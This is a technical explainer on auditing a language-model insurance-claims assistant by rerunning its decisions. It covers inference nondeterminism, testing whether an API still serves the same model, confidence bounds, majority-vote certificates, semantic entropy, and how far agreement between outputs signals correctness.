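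Some systems take a vote before they output anything, so for each rerun an auditor has to repeat the whole vote, including the rule for breaking ties. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that assigns billing codes to medical visits. The program runs a classifier several times in parallel, takes the majority for each element of the assessment and breaks ties by choosing the first prediction in a sorted list. If the insurer's assistant broke ties this way and sorted alphabetically, "pay" would win every tie against "refer" or "refuse".

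### What breaks the link to the original decision

Even careful reruns may test a different system from the one that wrote the letter. The provider may have replaced the model with a new version under the same name. Part of the input may be gone, such as a memory of earlier conversations or passages retrieved by a search tool. The date can also matter, since an assistant given today's date with the claim might treat the claim as late.

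The way a provider serves requests also adds variation, even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 0.1) − 1000 gives 0, while (1000 − 1000) + 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

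The order changes because servers process requests in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, concludes that outputs vary because the server's load, and with it the batch size, changes from moment to moment, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *The Unseen Variable*, a later account of the work, reports that 1,000 requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, and that all 1,000 were identical once the researchers used calculations that do not depend on batch size. The 80 texts may have differed only in wording, so the figure doesn't show how often a decision would change. An auditor can allow for the effect by spreading the reruns over busy and quiet hours.

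An insurer that runs its own model can remove this variation, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for serving open models, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws even above temperature 0. If the insurer stored the seed, the auditor could reproduce the original letter exactly. Reruns with that same seed can't be used to estimate shares, because they all repeat a single draw.

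### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

An outsider can't inspect the model behind an API, the interface through which customers send requests, but can compare samples of its output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions of the same prompts from a reference and from the API, then test whether both samples could have come from one distribution. The reference can be a set of published weights or the same API at an earlier date. Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which for a single prompt is

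$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where *y* and *y′* are texts from the reference, *z* and *z′* are texts from the API, and *k* measures how similar two texts are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character. If nothing has changed, texts resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and the distance is zero apart from chance. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can pool the texts, deal them at random into two groups many times and recompute the distance each time.

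The test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save money. The test was much less likely to detect a mild reduction to 16-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint they tested failed, and the text from these endpoints appeared less varied than the original model's. Reruns through such an endpoint might make a decision look more stable than it is in the published model.

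A benchmark that providers or customers run at temperature 0 is a poor substitute. As Gao and colleagues point out, it checks only the most likely token at each step, so the probabilities of the alternatives could shift without affecting the score. For models with downloadable weights, *DiFR* (2025) summarises another option, the rank-based uniformity test. This test draws one completion per prompt from the API and about 100 from a local copy, then checks whether the API's completions rank among the local ones as a random draw would. It requires the local copy's token scores.

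Neither test can establish for the auditor whether the model's decisions changed. A model could fail because the provider changed its phrasing without changing its decisions. In the 2024 audits, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on a coding task (R² = 0.39). Passing the test is also weak evidence that the decisions stayed the same, because the test missed many alterations.

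Gao's method also needs several reference samples per prompt, which the insurer would have had to collect when it installed the assistant. If the insurer kept only one letter per claim, the auditor could rerun a few hundred randomly chosen old claims twice each. As long as the system is unchanged, a saved decision should match a rerun about as often as the two reruns match each other. If the reruns agreed with each other on 90% of claims but with the saved decisions on only 75%, something in the system or its inputs would have changed.

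### How temperature changes what the count measures

To find out whether the assistant would reach the same decision again, the auditor has to rerun it at the original temperature. A higher temperature can reveal alternatives that the original setting suppressed, but their shares then describe the model's behavior at the higher temperature. Ou and colleagues distinguish four sources of uncertainty. Repeating one prompt on one model, at either temperature, exposes the randomness of decoding but not the uncertainty from the input or the parameters, which stay fixed.

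Temperature can also change which decision is the most common. Suppose the assistant adopts one of three readings of the surveyor's notes, and a single token determines which. The reading that the tiles were harmless has a probability of 0.40 and leads to "pay". The readings that the tiles had worn out and that the householder had neglected them have a probability of 0.30 each and lead to "refuse".

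| Temperature | Share of "pay" | Share of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, most letters refuse the claim, but the assistant would pay every time at a temperature near 0, because the harmless reading is the most likely single step. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) distinguish sharpening the distribution of final answers, which always strengthens the leading answer, from lowering the temperature, which sharpens every token along the way. The auditor therefore can't calculate the shares at one temperature from the shares at another.

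Many studies mix temperatures for good reason. In the experiment on unobserved sequences described below, the researchers drew samples at temperature 1 and used their spread to predict whether a separate answer, drawn at 0.1, was correct. That design is sensible for a confidence score, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would repeat its answer at 0.1.

### When every rerun agrees

Suppose all ten reruns say "pay". The observed share of other decisions is zero, but a decision with a small share could easily have failed to appear. If the other decisions together have share *q*, then *n* reruns all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5%:

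$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Reruns, all agreeing | Upper bound on the combined share of other answers | Chance of missing an answer with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 0.2% |

Five identical letters are thus compatible with an assistant that would decide differently nearly half the time. It takes 59 reruns to get the bound below 5%, and the bound then shrinks roughly as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of reruns.

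In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning when nobody knows the list of possible answers or how many samples they will need. Their bound limits the probability of any single answer that has not yet appeared. It has to hold after every draw and uses only a third of the total error allowance. With an allowance of 5%, the bound is about 10% after 59 draws.

### Seven, two and one

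Now suppose the ten reruns give "pay" seven times, "refuse" twice and "refer" once. The estimated share of "pay" is 0.70. A common way to attach a range to such a fraction is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ in *n* reruns, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

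which here runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. (The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, does badly on small samples. For ten agreeing reruns it gives an interval of zero width.) The intervals for the other two decisions are also wide, at 0.06 to 0.51 for "refuse" and 0.02 to 0.40 for "refer".

The auditor can report that "pay" came up most often, but can't claim that the assistant pays in most runs, because a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time. If 70 out of 100 runs gave "pay", the interval would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.78, and the auditor could make that claim. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many reruns.

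To keep the interval reliable, the auditor shouldn't count the saved letter as an eleventh result and should set the number of reruns beforehand. The saved letter may have come from a slightly different system, and somebody may have picked this file for audit because the decision looked odd. An auditor who keeps rerunning until "pay" is comfortably ahead will tend to stop at a lucky moment and overstate the lead.

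### Answers that no rerun produced

The Good–Turing estimate is a standard way to estimate the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared. It divides the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of draws. In the 7–2–1 count, only "refer" appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10. The reasoning is that if we set aside each of the ten letters in turn and check whether its decision occurs among the other nine, only the referral is new, which suggests that roughly one further draw in ten would also be new.

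The estimate is wrong for this claim, because the assistant may choose only among three decisions and all three have appeared. The estimate would be informative if the auditor counted something open-ended, such as the clause that each letter cites or the amount it offers. It is also very rough with so few draws. If all ten letters agreed, the estimate would be zero, even though the upper bound on the combined probability of the other answers would still be 26%.

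For short answers, token probabilities can be used to calculate the probability of unseen answers instead of estimating it. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers and subtract the total from 1. In their example, the samples contain "vatican", with probability 0.48, and "vatican city", with 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all other answers. Each answer's probability has to include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the figure for "vatican" covers every answer that begins with that word, and the total counts "vatican city" twice.

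They tested this remainder on 500 trivia questions with Falcon-40B, an older open model. It predicted errors about as well as the entropy of the sampled answers, a measure of their spread. It did so even with a single sample, whereas the performance of the entropy measures depended on the number of samples. A version that adjusted the probabilities for answer length performed worst, and got worse with more samples.

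This is good evidence that methods which look only at observed answers discard useful information, at least when there are few samples. The remainder won't help with a letter, because nearly all the probability lies on letters that nobody has sampled, and most of those may reach the same decision in other words. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder also doesn't measure how probability is divided among the answers that did appear. If an assistant wrote only the word "pay" or "refuse", each half the time, the remainder would be zero once both had appeared.

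### What a majority vote guarantees

Instead of reporting shares, a system can rerun the decision and output the most frequent answer. This is called self-consistency, and Cordero-Encinar and Duncan calculate how reliable the vote is. They assume independent reruns and a single most common answer, the *mode* of the model's distribution. If there are *k* possible answers and the mode leads the runner-up by a gap of $\delta$ in share, then

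$$P(\text{the vote misses the mode}) \le (k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

Suppose the true shares were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a gap of 0.50. The bound is 57% for ten reruns and falls below 5% at 30 reruns. It is loose, since the exact probability that "pay" fails to win outright in ten reruns is only 5.3%. The gap matters far more than the choice of formula, because the required number of reruns grows with $1/\delta^2$.

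Nobody knows the true gap in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also propose a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets before each rerun that the current leader will come up again. If the leader has no advantage, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The rule keeps two such accounts, one for the leader against the runner-up and one for the leader against all remaining answers together, and stops when both reach 20. The 5% limit holds no matter when the reruns stop, so the auditor can check the count after each one.

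Suppose "pay" leads and "refuse" is second throughout the 7–2–1 count. With one of the settings that Cordero-Encinar and Duncan recommend for bet size, the accounts end at 2.7 and 7.0, which is too little to certify "pay" as the mode. After 30 reruns in the same proportions, the first account would be at about 32 and the second far higher. If every rerun returned "pay", the rule would stop after seven. It would then certify "pay" as the most common answer, but other decisions could still have a combined share of up to 35%.

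Certificates differ in what they establish about the leading answer:

- Ota and colleagues certify that an answer chosen beforehand is the mode. This suits an auditor, because the saved letter has already singled out "pay".
- *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies that an answer has more than half the total share. With three decisions, a mode could have as little as 34%.

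Both kinds concern one prompt, and a certificate for this claim doesn't extend to the insurer's other claims. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The leading answer had an average share of only about 0.43, yet a test at the 5% level certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Each certificate could be right about its own problem and still be a poor guide to how the model behaves on AIME in general. They also show that an insurer with a fixed number of runs can estimate the average share over all its claims most precisely by spreading the runs as widely as possible, with one counted run per claim.

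None of these certificates establishes that the answer is true. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write at one point that the vote is "correct" with a certain probability, but their theorem is about whether the vote matches the mode, the model's most common answer. In their results on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 61.6% of questions with ten samples per question and on 62.2% with 100. The extra samples identified the model's most common answer more reliably, but that answer was still wrong on more than a third of questions.

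*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that the error of the vote falls exponentially with the number of samples when the correct answer has a larger share than any wrong one. Checking this condition requires knowing the correct answer, so counting the results of reruns isn't enough. If the policy has the endorsement on old roofs and the assistant overlooks it every time, seven reruns are enough to certify the wrong answer, "pay", and every further rerun strengthens the certificate.

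## Comparing outputs by wording, meaning and effect

To count how many reruns agree, the auditor needs a rule for when two outputs match. If the model filled in a form with three boxes, two outputs would match when they ticked the same box, but ten letters about the ceiling will probably all be worded differently. The rule has to ignore some of these differences, and a poorly chosen rule can make a divided set of letters look unanimous or the reverse.

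### Word overlap

The Jaccard index is a simple measure of surface similarity. It divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one letter reads: "The claim is covered under section 4 and will be paid." A second reads: "The claim is not covered under section 4 and will not be paid." The two letters make opposite decisions but share eleven of their twelve distinct words, an overlap of 0.92. A third letter reads: "We approve payment in full." It makes the same decision as the first, but their overlap is 0 because "paid" and "payment" count as different words and they have no others in common. No cut-off on word overlap can therefore group the first letter with the third and separate it from the second.

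*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) notes that the index misses negation and ignores word order. For example, "The storm caused the damage, not the householder" and "The householder caused the damage, not the storm" have an overlap of exactly 1. But the index takes almost no computation, and it is good enough for finding near-copies that a person can read together.

### Embeddings

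An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with related content tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. It can be high for "We approve payment in full" and "will be paid", although the two phrases share no words. But a letter refusing the same claim also mentions the policy, the ceiling and a payment, so its embedding may be close to that of an approval. Wang and Zhang caution that semantically similar responses can still differ in crucial details, and in a claims letter the decision may be one word among two hundred. The auditor would also have to choose a cut-off between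 "same" and "different", which requires pairs of letters that somebody has already read.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to classify a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. On this approach, two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough. For example, "We will pay £4,000 for the ceiling" entails "We will pay for the ceiling", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the amount could be £400.

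A comparison of two answers' meanings has to include the question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note that the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about the capital of France. They tried a small NLI model and several general-purpose language models as judges of entailment, and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

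Programs that use "two-way entailment" can apply different criteria. Suppose an NLI model gives a pair of letters a probability of 0.15 for entailment, 0.80 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, in both directions. Wang and Zhang's description requires the model to predict entailment, so the letters would stay in separate groups. Lin and colleagues require only that entailment be more probable than contradiction, so they would group the letters together.

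### Extracted decisions

The auditor can reduce each letter to a label and check whether the labels match, rather than compare whole texts. A program can assign the label by reading a fixed field, searching for set phrases or prompting a second model to choose from a list.

The difficulty is then in choosing the labels. If the only labels are "pay", "refuse" and "refer", a letter offering £4,000 gets the same label as one offering £400, so an insurer worried about cost should extract the amount as well. A letter that offers payment for the ceiling but not the tiles needs its own label or a rule that assigns it to one of the three.

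### Semantic entropy

Once the outputs are in groups, semantic entropy condenses the groups into one number. Farquhar and colleagues published the method in *Nature*, extending a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. Its purpose is to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that another random draw would give a different one. The discrete form needs only the texts:

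1. Run the same prompt *M* times, each time in a fresh context.
2. Put the first output in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next output with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, add the output to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one. Repeat until every output has a group.
4. Divide the size of each group *k* by *M* to get its share, $p_k$.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares:

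$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For ten letters in groups of 7, 2 and 1, this gives

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Ten letters that agree would give 0, and ten that all differ would give ln 10, or 2.30. With five letters, the maximum is only 1.61, so scores from different numbers of reruns are comparable only if each is divided by its maximum. An entropy of 0 is no stronger evidence than the ten matching reruns discussed earlier.

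Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each rewording as a different answer. The discrete form did about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old, and the answers were single sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about a current model writing letters. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that the method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

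Entropy describes the whole set of letters, so it is 0.80 whether the saved letter's decision is "pay", with a share of 0.7, or "refer", with a share of 0.1. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured how much this matters in their own company's system for answering questions about databases. They replaced entropy with the share of samples that matched the displayed answer, keeping the matching rule fixed, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.02. The displayed answer was rarely an outlier among the samples. An auditor looking at one particular letter, perhaps because it seemed odd, can't assume the same of that letter and should report its own share.

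### When exact matching is enough

If answers are numbers or labels, an NLI model may be unnecessary. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, proposes a measure called answer instability, which applies the same entropy formula to the final answers a parser extracts from each output. The parser treats 26 and 26.00 as equal.

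They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes 520 prompt-model pairs, and drew five outputs for each at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. Instability predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy:

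| Model | AUROC, answer instability | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.766 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.609 |

But the semantic entropy in this comparison also grouped answers by exact match, and Arana and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two measures functionally equivalent on such tasks. The tie was therefore built in. It isn't evidence that a similarity model is unnecessary for open text, where they expect their measure to overstate uncertainty. (Equivalent measures on the same outputs should also have identical scores, so the small gaps for the two GPT models are hard to interpret. The reported confidence intervals almost coincide.)

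The constraint prompts also make the method look better than it is. On these prompts, the parser recorded only whether an output met the constraint, which was also the criterion for correctness, so anyone with the parser could check the answer directly. Instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on these prompts, compared with 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice.

The study shows that disagreement among extracted answers is a useful warning of error. The majority answer was wrong in 61 of the 99 pairs with any disagreement and in 40 of the 421 with none. No comparison of outputs could have caught the 40 errors where the answers all agreed.

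### Graded similarity

Grouping outputs requires judging every pair as either the same or different, even when two outputs only partly agree. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. A letter that approves payment for the ceiling but not the tiles is a similar case.

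Their alternative treats each output as a point in a graph and connects outputs *i* and *j* with a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which can be the entailment probability averaged over both directions. The degree of an output is the sum of its weights, including the weight of 1 with itself. The uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{ij}$$

If every weight is 0 or 1, groups of 7, 2 and 1 letters give 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. This is the probability that two letters drawn at random with replacement disagree. A letter's degree divided by *M* is its answer share, which is 0.7 for a letter that says "pay".

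The advantage appears with partial agreement. Suppose seven letters pay in full, two pay for the ceiling only and one refuses:

| Treatment of the two partial payments | Semantic entropy | Degree measure |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Merged with full payment | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Weight of 0.5 with full payment, 0 with refusal | Needs a yes or no | 0.32 |

Lin and colleagues also derive a graded count of the groups from the same graph. When every weight is 0 or 1, this count is 3 both for groups of 7, 2 and 1 and for groups of 4, 3 and 3, so it doesn't reflect how evenly the outputs are divided. The degree measure rises from 0.46 in the first case to 0.66 in the second.

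A weight of 0.5 is ambiguous, however. An NLI model gives the probability that one text entails the other, which is different from how much meaning they share. That probability could be 0.5 because two letters half agree, or because the model can't parse a clumsy sentence.

### Comparison by effect

Some outputs can be run as code, so their results can be compared instead of their text. The best-studied case is text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into database queries. To count the claims that the insurer paid, one query might select rows `WHERE decision = 'pay'` and another `WHERE decision NOT IN ('refuse', 'refer')`. Both return the same number if the column contains only `pay`, `refuse` and `refer`. Replacing `=` with `<>` in the first query barely changes its text but makes it count the claims that were not paid.

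In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) sampled several SQL queries per question, ran them, grouped those that returned identical rows and used each group's share of the samples as the confidence. They compared this with grouping by embedding and with grouping by schema, meaning the tables, columns and constants that a query mentions. Grouping by results had the highest AUROC of any black-box method in all eight combinations of four models and two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Its average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for schema and 0.64 for embeddings. The lead over schema was sometimes only 0.01, and the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are several generations old.

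Comparing query results still requires a definition of "the same". One query may return a customer's name and another the name and customer number. Venkat and Anjali first required identical rows, then tried a relaxed rule that allowed extra columns. The relaxed rule raised the AUROC of the entropy score from 0.696 to 0.715 and from 0.715 to 0.721 in two runs on BIRD, and from 0.725 to 0.743 on Spider. The gains are small, and another language model judged which answers were correct, but they suggest that the strict rule counted some agreeing answers as different.

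Empty results are a particular problem because queries can return nothing for unrelated reasons and still appear to agree. *ReToolSQL* (2026) samples 16 queries and discards those that fail or return nothing before it takes the largest group. Discarding empty results would often have been a good choice on BIRD, where Venkat and Anjali found that only 6.5% and 3.2% of answers with an empty final result were right in their two runs, but on Spider 73.0% were right. Counting empty results separately seems safer than deleting them.

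Queries can also return the same result by coincidence. If the insurer has paid only storm claims so far this year, a count of all paid claims and a count of paid storm claims will match until it pays another kind of claim. Running both queries on a second database with more varied claims would show the difference.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, lists the drawbacks of execution as delay, computing power and the need for a safe environment, and suggests embeddings or schema as fallbacks that need fewer resources. A safe environment matters most when running an output would change something. An auditor can run the assistant ten times against a copy of the payment system, so that the householder isn't really paid ten times, and compare the payee, amount and date of each attempted payment.

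### Long texts

Whole letters seldom entail each other because they include different details. One mentions the surveyor's photographs, another the policy excess. If letters must entail each other to be grouped together, ten letters that all agree to pay the claim could end up in ten groups, with an entropy of 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues met this problem with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Regenerating a sentence didn't help, because the new one might be about the person's family when the old one was about their profession. They instead split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and they computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On these biographies, the method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

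SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, does not use questions. It scores each sentence of the original text by the average probability that a rerun contradicts it. If four of ten reruns clearly contradicted "The tiles were in place before the storm" and the others supported it, the sentence would score about 0.4. The calculation leaves out the NLI model's "neutral" category, so a letter that never mentions the tiles still counts partly for or against the sentence. The auditor should therefore check how many letters address the point.

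Either approach can reveal differences between outputs that reach the same decision. For example, all ten letters might agree to pay, but six might attribute the leak to the storm while four cite a clause about accidental damage. This counts as disagreement only if the insurer needs the reason to be stable as well as the decision.

### Errors in grouping

A grouping error changes the score even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the program merges the two refusals with the seven approvals, it creates false agreement. The groups of 7, 2 and 1 become 9 and 1, entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and the share of "pay" appears to be 0.9. If the program splits the seven approvals into four that state an amount and three that don't, it creates false disagreement. Entropy rises to 1.28 and the largest share falls to 0.4. False disagreement usually leads the insurer to do an unnecessary review,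 whereas false agreement can let a doubtful payment through.

NLI models wrongly treat two answers as disagreeing when the link between them depends on the facts behind them. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many students became heroes. One answer is "These three became heroes" and the other lists three names, so they agree on the number, but their NLI similarity is only 0.015. The same error can occur when one answer is more precise than another. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of a television service where some answers gave the exact day and others only the year. Their program put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

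The order of the outputs can also matter, because the algorithm compares each one only with the first member of a group. The order makes no difference if A matching B and B matching C implies that A matches C, but approximate rules don't guarantee this. Suppose the auditor treats amounts within £100 of each other as equal and the letters offer £3,900, £4,000 and £4,100. If the program starts with £4,000, all three form one group and the entropy is 0. If it starts with £3,900, the £4,100 letter is left out and the entropy is 0.64. Venkat and Anjali's relaxed rule can also give groups that depend on order, but forming the groups a different way changed them for only 16, 13 and 1 answers in three evaluations of roughly 1,000 to 1,500 answers each, and moved the AUROC by 0.002 at most. Shuffling the outputs and grouping them again is a quick way to check whether order has as little effect under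 a new rule.

### Checking the groups by hand

For a single claim, the auditor can read all ten letters and write down the decision in each before looking at the program's groups, then compare those decisions with the groups. This takes a few minutes, and the choice of similarity model then hardly matters.

If a program groups the letters for thousands of claims, the auditor should check its grouping on a sample. The auditor could draw one pair of letters from the same group in each of 100 claims, then one pair from different groups in each of 100 claims that have more than one group. Two people who don't know the grouping then judge whether the letters in each pair give the same decision. A same-group pair that they judge different is a false agreement, and a different-group pair that they judge the same is a false disagreement. The auditor should keep the two error rates separate because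 the errors have different consequences. If there are no errors in 100 pairs of one kind, the 95% upper bound on that error rate is about 3%.

Drawing only one pair of each kind per claim is important because many pairs from the same claim could make one mistake look like a pattern. A single misplaced letter in a group of seven makes six of the group's pairs wrong. If the two readers often disagree, the definition of "the same decision" needs revising before anyone attributes the errors to the program.

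### Matching the measure to the output

| Output | Comparison | Pairs to read first |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and numbers | Exact match after standardising the format, then shares or entropy | Outputs where the parser may have picked the wrong label |
| Short answers in free text | Two-way entailment with the question attached, then semantic entropy, or degree if answers partly overlap | Answers that differ only in precision |
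| Long texts | The extracted decision, plus a separate comparison of each factual claim | Claims that most other texts omit |
| Queries and other actions | The result of running them in a safe environment | Empty results and possible coincidences |

The ceiling letters belong in two rows. The auditor can measure whether the householder would get the same money again by extracting just the decision and the amount from each letter. To find out whether the assistant would again treat the slipped tiles as harmless, the auditor has to compare the letters on that claim, and a letter that doesn't mention the tiles can't count as agreement.

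## When agreement between outputs indicates a correct answer

Suppose the auditor has rerun the ceiling claim ten times, and the assistant approves payment in all ten letters. That is some evidence that the decision is stable. Whether it is also evidence that payment was the right decision depends on how often the assistant's runs all agree on a wrong one.

### The condition

Call a decision unanimous if every rerun reaches it. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy over many claims, *r* the fraction of its right decisions that are unanimous, and *w* the fraction of its wrong decisions that are unanimous. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a unanimous decision is right:

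$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

Agreement between outputs is evidence that a decision is correct only if right decisions are unanimous more often than wrong ones.

Suppose the assistant decides 80% of claims correctly, and 90% of its right decisions are unanimous. The table shows how 1,000 claims would divide for two values of *w*:

| | *w* = 30% | *w* = 80% |
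|---|---|---|
| Right and unanimous | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 60 | 160 |
| Right, with some disagreement | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, with some disagreement | 140 | 40 |
| Accuracy of unanimous decisions | 92% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the rest | 36% | 67% |

If *w* is 30%, unanimity raises the probability that a decision is right from 80% to 92%, and a human who checked only the 220 claims with some disagreement would find 140 of the 200 errors. If *w* is 80%, unanimity raises the probability only to 82%, and the human would miss four in five errors. If *w* is 95%, unanimity lowers the probability to 79%, so it is slight evidence against the decision. The ten letters look the same in every case, so the insurer can learn *w* only from claims that somebody has checked.

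The starting accuracy also matters. Unanimity multiplies the odds of a right decision by *r*/*w*, which is 3 when *w* is 30%. On a difficult type of claim that the assistant gets right only 40% of the time, the same factor would raise the chance that a unanimous decision is right to just 67%.

The experiment by Arana and colleagues gives real values for *r* and *w*. Of the 419 right majority answers, 381 were unanimous, so *r* was 91%. Of the 101 wrong ones, 40 were unanimous, so *w* was 40%. Unanimity raised the probability of a right answer from 81% to 90%. The rates for claims letters could be very different.

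### Why extra reruns stop helping

Extra reruns at first make unanimity better evidence of a correct answer, because they expose decisions that were unanimous by luck. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the assistant always decides 700 correctly and always decides 100 wrongly. On the other 200 it is right half the time at random, so its overall accuracy is 80%. When two letters match, their decision is right 83% of the time. This rises to 87% when five letters match and 87.5% when ten do.

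The figure then stays at 87.5% however many letters the auditor adds, because nearly all the remaining unanimous errors come from the 100 claims on which the assistant makes the same mistake every time, as it does with the overlooked endorsement. The value of agreement therefore depends mostly on how common such claims are.

### The consistency hypothesis

Many methods that compare outputs assume that right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that they could test:

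- *Sim-correct*: a right output is more similar to the other right outputs than a wrong output is.
- *Sim-separate*: right outputs are more similar to each other than wrong outputs are to each other.
- *Sim-any*: a right output is more similar to the other outputs in general than a wrong output is.

Sim-separate is closest to the condition that *r* exceeds *w*, except that it uses degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgment. Sim-any is the only one of the three that an auditor can use on a new claim, because the other two require knowing which outputs are correct.

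To test each statement on a group of questions, the researchers separated the similarity scores of correct outputs from those of incorrect ones, then used a one-sided t-test to check whether the correct outputs had a significantly higher mean. They ran this test on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and text-to-SQL, with 30 outputs per question. Correct outputs had the higher mean on all eight datasets and under all three statements.

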